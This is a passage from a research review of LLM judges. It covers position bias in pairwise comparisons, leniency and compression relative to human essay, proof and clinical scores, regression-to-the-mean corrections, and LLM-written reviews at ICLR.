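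When the judges scored the answers separately, the average difference was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan argues that forcing a choice creates winners where there is no real difference in quality. This may be true of many pairs, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so a better answer had little room to score higher, and a side-by-side comparison can reveal differences that a ten-point scale misses.

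Separate scores and direct comparisons diverge more when answers are close. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of pairs in the easy set and 42% in the hard set. We can't tell from these agreement rates which format was right.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs summarise 200 Guardian science articles and made the summaries nearly equal in length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed their choice on 24–53% of pairs.

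Random variation accounts for a much larger share of these reversals in some models than in others. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini reversed on 46% of pairs but changed only 1.6% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the same prompt. GPT-OSS-120b reversed on 24% of pairs and changed 15% of its verdicts on repetition, so more than half of its reversals could be noise. It chose the first position in both orders on 11% of pairs and the second position in both orders on 12%, so it had no clear overall preference for either.

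The favoured position depended on the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, judges favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs when the article came first, and the second summary in both orders on 26% when the article came last. A judge that favours the first answer with one prompt may therefore not do so with another.

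Zarei and colleagues also tested whether reversals were more common when the two summaries were more alike. The average similarity of the texts, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.876 for pairs that reversed and 0.868 for pairs that did not. Similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, because two nearly identical summaries can differ by one serious factual error. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a smaller quality gap makes reversals more likely.

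### What changes when the judge can call a tie

In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, letting judges call a tie instead of choosing between answers they couldn't separate reduced reversals in seven of the eight combinations. But the total share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six, because many pairs now had one-sided ties.

The threshold model explains why. A tie option replaces the single cut-off at equality with two, one on each side of a zone of ties. Equal answers are now in the middle of that zone, so their verdict is less likely to change than before, but a pair near either edge can move between a tie and a win. If the zone is wide compared with the push, and pairs are spread evenly across quality gaps, swapping the order changes the verdict on about twice as many pairs. Each change is half as large, because moving from a win to a tie is half the change from a win to a loss.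 The total effect of order on the number of wins should therefore stay the same.

The next table tests this by counting a one-sided tie as half a reversal. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| Judge and position of article | Reversals, no tie option | Reversals, tie option | One-sided ties | Reversals plus half of one-sided ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first | 28.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 30.9 |
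| GPT-4o-mini, last | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, first | 27.1 | 12.8 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, last | 48.6 | 32.3 | 24.8 | 44.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, first | 25.2 | 14.3 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, last | 23.7 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, last | 32.7 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

For the three judges that used the tie option, the last column is within 4 points of the first column of figures. The option mostly split the effect of order into smaller steps without reducing it. DeepSeek almost never called a tie, but offering the option raised its reversals by 17 points when the article came first. The new wording seems to have strengthened its preference for the first summary.

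A second change to the procedure helped more. Zarei and colleagues had judges write an analysis of each summary on its own, then compare the summaries on four criteria with ties allowed. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 44–65% compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. However, judges consistently picked the same winner in only 9–29% of comparisons and consistently called a tie in 51–67%. The researchers had no human labels, so it is unclear how many of these ties were correct.

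Most of the remaining inconsistency concerned how much important information the summaries contained. The median inconsistency rate was 43% on that criterion and 4% on fluency. The procedure would therefore give stable verdicts mainly on fluency, where judges usually called a tie in both orders.

### Favouring the model that is usually right

In the pairs discussed so far, which answer is better is often debatable. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, an older study of mathematics. They had eight open-weight models solve problems from three datasets and then judge pairs of solutions. The judge had to decide whether both solutions were correct, neither was, or only one was, and if only one, which.

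When exactly one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote it. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct solution came from the model that was much better at the dataset overall, but accuracy was low, often below 20%, when it came from the weaker model. Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincingly, and they could predict 70–75% of judgments from simple features of the language.

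This looks like a push that works at a large quality gap, since a right answer and a wrong one are as far apart as two maths answers can be. But problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and many may contain a trap that also misleads the judge. The judge would then favour the strong model's answer because the judge made the same mistake, regardless of style. Relying on a style that is usually reliable can also raise a judge's average accuracy while making it fail on exactly these problems. The judges in this experiment are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

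### Two good answers or two poor ones

Nobody appears to have tested whether the overall quality of two answers affects reversals when the gap between them stays the same. The existing studies either cover a narrow range of quality or change the overall quality and the gap together. The answers in Yagubyan's study and the summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study all came from capable models. Feng and colleagues' easy set includes answers from very weak models, while their hard set contains only answers from one strong model. Shi and colleagues used the same opponent throughout, so on MT-Bench a larger gap often meant that the answer compared with Vicuna's was better.

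The closest evidence again comes from Stephan and colleagues. Their four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. This suggests that judges accept poor work too readily, but the result shows how well they recognised errors, not whether the order of the answers changed their choice. Incorrect solutions also tend to come from harder problems, which are themselves harder to judge.

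A judge could plausibly reverse its choice more often between two good answers or between two poor ones. If its impressions of quality bunch together near the top of the scale, two good answers will look closer than two poor ones with the same true gap, so its choice between the good ones should reverse more often. But poor answers may fail in different ways, for example when one is incomplete and the other contains a false claim, and the judge may not rank those faults consistently. An experiment could separate these effects by taking pairs that people scored 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9 out of 10, and running each pair many times in both orders.

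## LLM scores compared with human marks

Comparing an LLM judge's scores with human marks shows how lenient or severe it is at each level of quality when nobody is trying to push its scores. The judge may be equally lenient or severe at every level, or it may compress its scores, marking weak work more generously than strong work. Compression is the greater worry for oversight because it can raise the scores of bad work towards the pass mark before anyone tries to push them.

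### Similar rankings, very different scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The ENEM scale runs from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection of school essays with human marks. Each judge scored every essay three times.

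On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks. The most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points between the two judges. Yet all 12 judges' scores had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, because it stays the same when a judge adds or subtracts a fixed number of points on every essay.

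The two trained human raters of the ASAP essays differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven LLM judges spanned 15–33%. Eleven judges usually span a wider range than two people, but the LLM judges still varied about 8 to 15 times as much on a like-for-like measure of spread.

Severity can also change between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed how the judges ranked by severity, but rewording the English one changed the ranking considerably.

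An LLM judge's severity also depends on which students' essays it marks. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had LLMs mark about 1,500 essays from trial runs of Estonia's national exams on a 27-point scale. In year 9, the average error ranged from −3.66 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to +1.71 for GPT-4.1, with o4-mini at zero. In year 12, GPT-4.1's average error rose to +4.68 points.

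Two models marked both year levels, and both were about 3 points more lenient in year 12. Most of this difference came from lower human marks. The human average fell from 16.1 to 13.9, while GPT-4.1's average rose from 17.8 to 18.6. The two rubrics have the same structure, but examiners expect more of older students, and the models may not have raised their standard to match. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be lenient lowered its marks by only 0.4 points.

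*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three essay collections. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, scored the grammar of English learners' essays 1.04 points below the human marks, but their cohesion only 0.12 below. The prompt did not identify the writers as learners, so the model may have scored their grammar by a native speaker's standard.

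A single model can err in opposite directions on two exams at the same university. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had 17 open-weight models mark a computer vision exam and a machine learning exam, each with marks from two human graders. Under a neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 were too generous on the machine learning exam. On the computer vision exam, the models' average errors ranged from 7.35 points too low to 1.68 too high, out of 35. In a test on part of each class, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.5 points too low on computer vision and 9.6 too high on machine learning.

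Whether an instruction to be strict helps depends on these starting errors. Habibullah and colleagues added a preamble telling the models to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for work that does not run. It made all 17 models less accurate on the computer vision exam, but it made seven of them more accurate on the machine learning exam because it offset some of their generosity.

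Scores also depend on whether the model has the reference solution. The small model Gemini Flash-Lite marked the computer vision exam 1.8 points too low with the solution in its prompt and 3.3 points too high without it. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, showed almost no bias with the solution. It differed from the average of the two human graders by 1.64 points, while the graders differed from each other by 2.61. Averaging the graders' marks removes some of their noise, which favours the model, but the model also did better than a human grader in a test that compared it with each grader separately.

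LLM judges therefore have no general tendency to be lenient. These averages cover all the work on an exam, so the statistical objection to sorting work by its human mark does not apply to them.

### Weak essays and regression to the mean

Sunkavalli divided the Brazilian essays into fifths by human mark. The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human marks in the weakest fifth and 216 points below them in the strongest. Taken at face value, these differences show that the judges severely compressed the range of marks.

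Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the judges were equally severe on every essay. A human mark reflects the quality of the essay plus some error. The essays with the lowest marks include many that the marker underrated, so on average they deserved higher marks than they received. A judge that scores them correctly will therefore seem lenient.

The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the marks, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If the reliability is R, and quality and errors both follow bell curves, then

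$$\text{expected quality} = \text{average mark} + R \times (\text{mark} - \text{average mark})$$

If R is 0.7, essays marked 30 points below average are truly about 21 points below it. An unbiased judge would score them 21 points below average and so look 9 points too lenient. It would look 9 points too severe on essays marked 30 points above average.

A rough calculation shows how much regression to the mean could affect the results for the Brazilian essays. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points. If they followed a bell curve, the weakest fifth would average about 250 points below the mean and the strongest fifth about 250 above. With a reliability of 0.7, regression to the mean would make the judges look 76 points more lenient than they were on the weakest fifth and 76 points more severe than they were on the strongest. After correction, the judges would be about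 14 points too severe on the weakest fifth and 140 too severe on the strongest.

On these assumptions, judges still compress the scale but are no longer lenient towards weak essays. The marks' reliability would have to be as low as about 0.45 to explain the whole pattern without any compression. Their true reliability is unknown, because they come from websites where students submit practice essays, and each essay has only one mark. Sunkavalli therefore treats the original figures as upper bounds.

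### Sorting by one rater and measuring against another

The ASAP essays allow a better test because two trained raters marked each one independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's mark and then compared the judges with the second rater. If an essay is in the bottom group because the first rater was too harsh, the second rater has no reason to be harsh too. In the example above, essays that the first rater marked 30 points below average would get marks about 21 points below average from the second. An unbiased judge would do the same, so it would no longer look lenient.

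The table shows results for the four essay sets as percentages of each set's score range. The first column of figures averages Sunkavalli's published results for the 11 judges. The second shows how the typical judge's error changed from the weakest essays to the strongest, where a negative number means compression.

| Essay set | Average error of the judges | Change from weak to strong essays |
|---|---|---|
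| Set 1 | −24% | −14% |
| Set 2 | −14% | none clear |
| Set 7 | −31% | −27% |
| Set 8 | −8% | +8% |

All 11 judges compressed their scores on sets 1 and 7. Set 2 showed no compression, and on set 8, which consists of long narratives, the pattern reversed, with judges relatively harder on weak essays. Sunkavalli also applied the same procedure to the first rater. On sets 1 and 7, this rater seemed to stretch the scale, as expected from regression to the mean when a rater's own marks define the groups. Regression to the mean therefore does not explain the judges' compression on those sets.

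The compression may arise partly because scores cannot fall below the bottom of the scale. It was strongest on the sets where judges were most severe. A judge that scores a typical essay 31% of the range below the human mark cannot go that far below it when the human mark is already near the minimum, so the judge will appear less severe on weak essays. Four sets are too few to establish this. Compression could also be what makes the judges severe on average, since low scores for strong essays reduce a judge's average score.

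Compression on these sets does not mean that weak essays scored too high. On set 7, the judges scored essays about 3.7 points too low on average, on a scale spanning 12 points, and the error grew by about 3.3 points from weak essays to strong. If it grew steadily, the weakest essays scored about 2 points too low and the strongest about 5. The bigger risk for these students was that good essays would fail.

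### What the spread of scores shows

Compression also narrows the spread (standard deviation) of a judge's scores, and researchers can check for this without sorting the essays. Random errors in the human marks make them more spread out than true quality. If the marks have a reliability of 0.7, the spread of true quality is only 84% of the spread of the marks (the square root of 0.7), and so is the spread of a perfect judge's scores. A real judge's random errors widen its spread too, so its scores may be compressed even if the figure is above 84%.

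The prompt can greatly change this spread. Kucia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score 24,728 essays from a newer version of the ASAP collection. Its scores had 71% of the human spread when the prompt gave only the scale, and 90% when it included the full rubric. The rubric also brought the average error from −0.39 to −0.05 points on a six-point scale. On the English learners' grammar, however, the full rubric narrowed the spread from 78% to 54% of the human spread.

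These collections have only one reference score per essay, so the study could not measure how much of the spread in human marks was error. But error alone could explain a figure of 54% only if the reliability of the grammar marks were below 0.3, which would make them nearly useless. Some compression of the LLM scores is more likely.

Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished between students on the computer vision exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied. Its marks had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the average of the two human graders' marks. The graders' marks correlated at 0.87, so human error is unlikely to explain the difference. Training the model on human marks raised its standard deviation to more than 7 points.

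### The two ends of a clinical scale

Doctors use the clock drawing test to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave LLMs the scoring rules and 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted scores towards the middle of the scale more than GPT-5 did.

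At the ends of a scale, however, every error is towards the middle, because a rater can only score a drawing worth 0 too high and a drawing worth 5 too low. Any inaccurate rater will therefore show some of this pattern. A fairer comparison is with an image model that the researchers trained on human scores. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of all drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. For each extra point in the human score, GPT-5's score also rose about 0.05 points less than the trained model's. So GPT-5 seems to compress the scale slightly more than the trained model does.

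Regression to the mean could also explain some of the pattern, since each drawing had only one human score. Only 97 of the roughly 12,700 drawings in the test set were scored 0. If human scorers mistakenly gave a 0 to even a small share of the drawings worth 1, those errors could be a noticeable part of the 97. Comparing GPT-5 with the trained model only partly controls for this, because the trained model learned from scores with the same errors.

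GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that human scorers had given a 4, but to only 22 of those they had given a 5. These nearly equal numbers suggest that GPT-5 could not tell a 4 from a 5, at least as the human scorers used those scores. Zhang and colleagues instead argue from them that GPT-5 can recognise an extreme case but is reluctant to give an extreme score. However, a judge that was merely reluctant to give 5s would still give more of them to the better drawings. Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt raised the share of 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly from 22% to 52%, which also supports the view that it could not tell the two scores apart. The examples helped much less at the bottom of the scale, where the share of 0s scored correctly rose from 35% to 41%.

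The errors at the ends of the scale also have little effect on the screening decision. In this study, a score of 3 or less counts as a sign of impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't change the result. Errors that cross the cut-off are more serious. Gemini and Claude gave a 3 or less to about 70% of the drawings that human scorers had rated 4 or 5, which would send many healthy people for further tests. They missed at most 4% of the drawings that human scorers had rated 3 or less.

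### Flawed proofs that pass

Mathematics provides clearer evidence of leniency towards bad work. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five LLMs wrote for 272 university-level problems. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, with 0.9 or above counting as a pass. Seven LLM judges scored the same proofs, and the table shows three of these judges. In the last column, the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is the published one, and the other two are estimates from the other columns.

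| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed | Share of sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

Out of every 100 proofs, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. These errors partly cancel, so its pass rate is close to the experts' 67.7%, and it looks well calibrated if one compares only the pass rates.

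Llama 4 Maverick is about as good as DeepSeek-V3 at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, but it is more lenient, mostly because it has a much higher threshold for failing a proof. If rejecting a flawed proof counts as a hit, Llama 4 Maverick's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.3, close to DeepSeek-V3's 1.4, while its criterion is about 1.3, compared with 0.45 for DeepSeek-V3.

If experts failed some sound proofs, judges could look more lenient than they are. Gonzalez and colleagues reduced this risk by assigning two experts to each problem where possible and using a third to settle disagreements. Human error could explain all of GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency only if 38% of the proofs the experts failed were sound. That is implausible, so much of the leniency is probably real, although the study did not apply a two-rater check like Sunkavalli's.

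The figures for flawed proofs make it hard to tell how bad a proof can be and still pass, because they combine proofs that scored 0.75, which have a single minor error, with proofs that are completely wrong. In some fields, such as analysis, many of the proofs were near misses. Judges that passed most near misses and few terrible proofs could have the same overall figures as judges that passed both at similar rates.

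Differences between fields are some evidence that quality matters. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorics proofs for looking rigorous and penalise complex analysis proofs for omissions that experts accept.

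But the proofs in the two fields also differed in quality. In combinatorics, the experts passed only 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, so scores had plenty of room to be too high. In complex analysis, nearly all the proofs were good, so scores could mostly only be too low. Compression would produce the same contrast, and so would ordinary inaccuracy combined with the limits of the scale. Regression to the mean is a smaller concern here, because random errors largely cancel in an average over a whole field. The experts in one field may also have been stricter than those in the other.

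The judges had to score each proof before explaining the score, and they might be less lenient if they worked through the proof first. Prompts that asked only for a pass or fail led to similar leniency, so the six-step scale does not seem to be the cause. Formatting may have played a small part for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, which gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

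### Answers on which examiners disagree

A judge can also look lenient because its marks are close to those of the more generous of two groups of examiners. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 LLM judges mark the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners' marks and the LLM judges' marks largely agreed on the ten answers where the official marking rule was clear.

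The rule does not cover answers that reach the right conclusion but leave out the decisive section of the law. For three such answers, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged between 5 and 8 on these answers, and none consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's. A judge that gave 7 would look about 2 points too lenient compared with the average of the three examiners, even though it agreed with two of them.

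All three answers were to the same question, so this case cannot show how often judges side with the more generous examiners. It does show that an answer can get a middling average either because examiners disagree about it or because they all consider it mediocre. Marks of 7, 7 and 1 average 5, as do three marks of 5, but a judge may treat the two answers quite differently.

Graders may also disagree more about weak work than strong work, which would make it hard to separate the effects of low quality and ambiguity. On the computer vision exam in the study by Habibullah and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash's remaining errors were concentrated on students with low marks, and the human graders disagreed more about those students too. Since the model had almost no overall bias, these errors look more like uncertainty than leniency.

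### A preference for particular numbers

Some of what looks like leniency or compression may be unrelated to quality, because language models tend to favour certain numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* by asking five small open-weight models to pick a random number from a score range. They averaged the probability of each number across ten wordings of the request. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability.

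They then used the results to correct the models' scores. If P(y) is the probability that a judge gives score y, the corrected probability is proportional to

$$P(y) \times \left(\frac{U(y)}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where U(y) is the probability under an even distribution, P_random(y) is the probability when the model picks at random, and λ is the strength of the correction, which the researchers tuned on a sample with human scores. If the model picks 4 twice as often as 3 when choosing at random, a full-strength correction (λ = 1) halves the odds of a 4 relative to a 3. A preference like this acts as a constant push in log-odds, so it mainly affects work on which the judge is undecided.

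Correcting for the numbers a model prefers when picking at random helped on some tasks. When the models rated the coherence of news summaries, the mean squared difference from human scores fell from 2.15 to 1.02, although much of the drop came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It fell only to 1.79 if the request for random numbers did not also describe the rating task. When the models rated the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the error fell only from 1.75 to 1.69. The preferred numbers are therefore not always the ones that distort a model's scores.

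Asato and colleagues measured the preference for particular numbers without any human marks, so regression to the mean cannot have produced it. In studies that do compare judges with people, however, a preference for a number in the middle of the scale can look like compression, and a preference for a high number can look like leniency, especially on weak work. If the preferred number is the lowest passing score, the judge will pass too much borderline work. If the pass mark were raised by one point, the same preference would make the judge fail work that should pass.

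## LLM reviews of conference papers

Studies of machine learning conferences can use several human scores for each paper, a real decision to accept or reject it, and reviews that people wrote with LLMs. Most studies of LLM judges lack these. Most of the public data comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which keeps reviews of rejected papers online. In 2023–2025, ICLR reviewers could give a paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it.

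Researchers have used these data in two ways. In experiments, they ask a model to review past papers, so they know what produced each score. In observational studies, they examine reviews that people submitted. Those scores affected real decisions, but the reviewers chose whether to use an LLM.

In both cases the human scores are a noisy standard. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that two scores for the same 2025 paper had a correlation of only 0.15 before its authors replied to the reviewers, and 0.33 afterwards.

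### Models asked to review past papers

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. For each possible score, the prompt included an example paper that had received that score from all of its human reviewers. Human scores averaged 5.70 and the model's averaged 6.86. The inflation was smaller for papers that people rated 7 or above. For ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, the model's scores were 2.48 points higher, while for those with a human average of 7.5 they were 0.34 points lower.

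These figures group papers by the same human scores used to judge the model, so regression to the mean explains part of the contrast. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimate that a typical ICLR 2025 paper's average human score has a reliability of 0.66. If the reliability is the same here, an unbiased reviewer would look about 0.7 points too generous on papers that humans scored 3.5 and 0.6 points too severe on those they scored 7.5. After this correction, GPT-5-mini is still about 1.7 points too generous on the weaker papers, compared with 0.3 on the stronger ones.

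Zhu and colleagues also report that 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers would have passed on the model's scores. This overstates the problem because they set the passing score at 5.0, low enough that at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters would pass on their human scores. Many rejected papers probably would too.

Telling the model to be a tough evaluator lowered its average score from 6.8 to 5.8. But the share of papers scoring 6 or more fell only from 82% to 80%, because most of the change came from scores moving from 8 to 6. On ICLR's scale, both 8 and 6 favour acceptance.

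Newer models do not all share this leniency. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics. The conference had rejected a third of the papers, accepted a third as posters and accepted a third as oral presentations, a greater honour. Scores that year were even numbers from 0 to 10. The table shows the median scores.

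| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably separated posters from orals. Gemini was lenient at every level. GPT-5.4 and Claude showed no clear leniency towards rejected papers, and they scored orals lower than people did. Regression to the mean could explain some of that severity, because a paper is more likely to become an oral if its human scores happen to be too high.

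The models also used a narrower range of scores than people did, never giving a 0 or a 10. This is partly because each paper had several human reviews but only one from each model, so people had more chances to give extreme scores.

The published test statistics don't fit a sample of 300 papers, but they closely fit one of 50 rejected and 100 accepted papers. If that was the real sample, GPT-5.4 scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, counting ties as half. The figure for average human scores was 92%, but those scores had informed the acceptance decisions. If there were only 50 posters and 50 orals, the failure to separate them would also be weaker evidence.

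Models can misjudge papers that human reviewers scored far from the acceptance line. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested simulated review panels on 50 rejected papers with human scores of 1–4 and 50 accepted papers with scores of 6–9. With a cut-off of 6, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 80% of papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 66%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

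The most lenient model was a small, older one, GPT-4o-mini. Huang and Zhou had it rate 11,513 ICLR 2025 papers from their titles and abstracts. It gave a score below 6 to only 0.5% of the papers that people scored below 6. It also ranked papers poorly. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the human averages, while a single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the average of the other reviewers' scores. Moving the cut-off so that the model rejected as many papers as people did improved its decisions, but they still agreed with human decisions much less than a single reviewer's did.

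### Sorting papers by a held-out review

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied reviews that people had submitted, mainly for about 19,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They estimated how much of each review's text followed the word frequencies of LLM writing, and called a review "LLM-aided" if the estimate exceeded 15%. About 27% of ICLR 2025 reviews exceeded this threshold.

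The label covers everything from polished grammar to a review that an LLM wrote entirely. It may also be biased. If LLMs use words of praise more often than people do, the method will be more likely to flag a generous review that a person wrote alone.

About 10,900 papers had both an LLM-aided review and an ordinary human one. For the same paper, LLM-aided scores were about a quarter of a point higher on average. To see whether this gap depended on quality, Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and used its score to sort the papers into four groups: 3 or less, 5, 6, and 8 or more. They compared the LLM-aided reviews in each group with the remaining human ones. LLM-aided scores were 0.4–0.5 points higher in the lowest group, but there was almost no gap for papers of medium and high quality.

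This is stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-5-mini because the study groups papers by a held-out review. Sunkavalli sorted essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with another rater for the same reason. A harsh held-out reviewer can put a decent paper in the lowest group, but the study then compares the LLM-aided reviews with those of other people, who have no particular reason to be harsh. If LLM-aided reviewers scored exactly as other reviewers do, there would be no gap in any group, however noisy the reviews were.

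However, a held-out review does not sort papers accurately. Two reviewers' final scores correlate at about 0.33, so a paper that the held-out reviewer scores two points below average is only about 0.7 points below average according to the others. The lowest group therefore contains many middling papers, and leniency towards truly weak ones may exceed half a point.

The same correlation gives a rough measure of compression. Papers with held-out scores of 3 and 8 differ by only about 1.7 points on average in their other human scores. The extra leniency of LLM-aided reviews shrinks by about 0.45 points over this range, so their scores rise about a quarter less than human scores do.

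Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with a different detector in an earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery*. They found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 scored papers 0.14 points higher on average, and 0.45 points higher when a separate human reviewer had given a 1. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.78. This study and the later one both include ICLR 2024, so their results are only partly independent.

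### Reviews written entirely by an LLM

To see how an LLM reviews papers without a human, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review past papers, including 540 from ICLR 2025. Almost all of its scores were between 6 and 7, whatever the held-out reviewer had thought of the paper.

Noise in the held-out review can't explain this, because it affects both kinds of score and the human scores still rose from group to group. GPT-4o may have barely been able to tell good papers from bad, or it may have been able to tell them apart but strongly tended to give a 6 or 7. The prompt also contained no example papers to show what a 3 or an 8 looks like. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

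A reviewer who gives nearly every paper the same score will inflate the scores of weak papers most, even while treating weak and strong papers alike. On ICLR 2025 papers written without detectable LLM help, GPT-4o scored 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did overall, but only 0.7 points higher on accepted papers.

Review text can be similarly uniform. *PRISM* (2026) found that human reviews of rejected papers identified more critical flaws than human reviews of accepted ones. None of the five automated systems it tested showed a significant difference of this kind. The human result is partly circular, because those reviews helped decide which papers ICLR rejected.

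The LLM-aided reviews that people submitted tracked quality much better than GPT-4o's own reviews. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people moderate the model's scores, for example by asking it to be more critical. But in many of these reviews, the reviewer may have already chosen a score and used the LLM only to polish the text.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined the 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated. As a check, they found 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated. The detector had independently given 50 of them the same label. This check shows that the detector catches blatant cases, but it doesn't measure how often the detector misses subtler ones.

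The scores in these reviews were somewhat informative about quality. Among papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This comparison favours people, because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones and averaging reduces noise. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores.

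*AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, found that the average score rose with the amount of AI text in a review. This pattern alone doesn't show that AI-written reviews are more lenient, because the averages don't compare reviews of the same paper.

### Decisions near the acceptance line

Even slight leniency could change many ICLR decisions, because so many papers are near the acceptance threshold. Arbuzov and colleagues found that by 2025, six in ten first-round scores were a 5 or a 6.

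Russo Latona and colleagues estimated how AI-assisted reviews affected acceptance decisions at ICLR 2024. They matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews, the same human scores on every review except the one being compared, and similar content. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted overall. When the scores shared by the two papers averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

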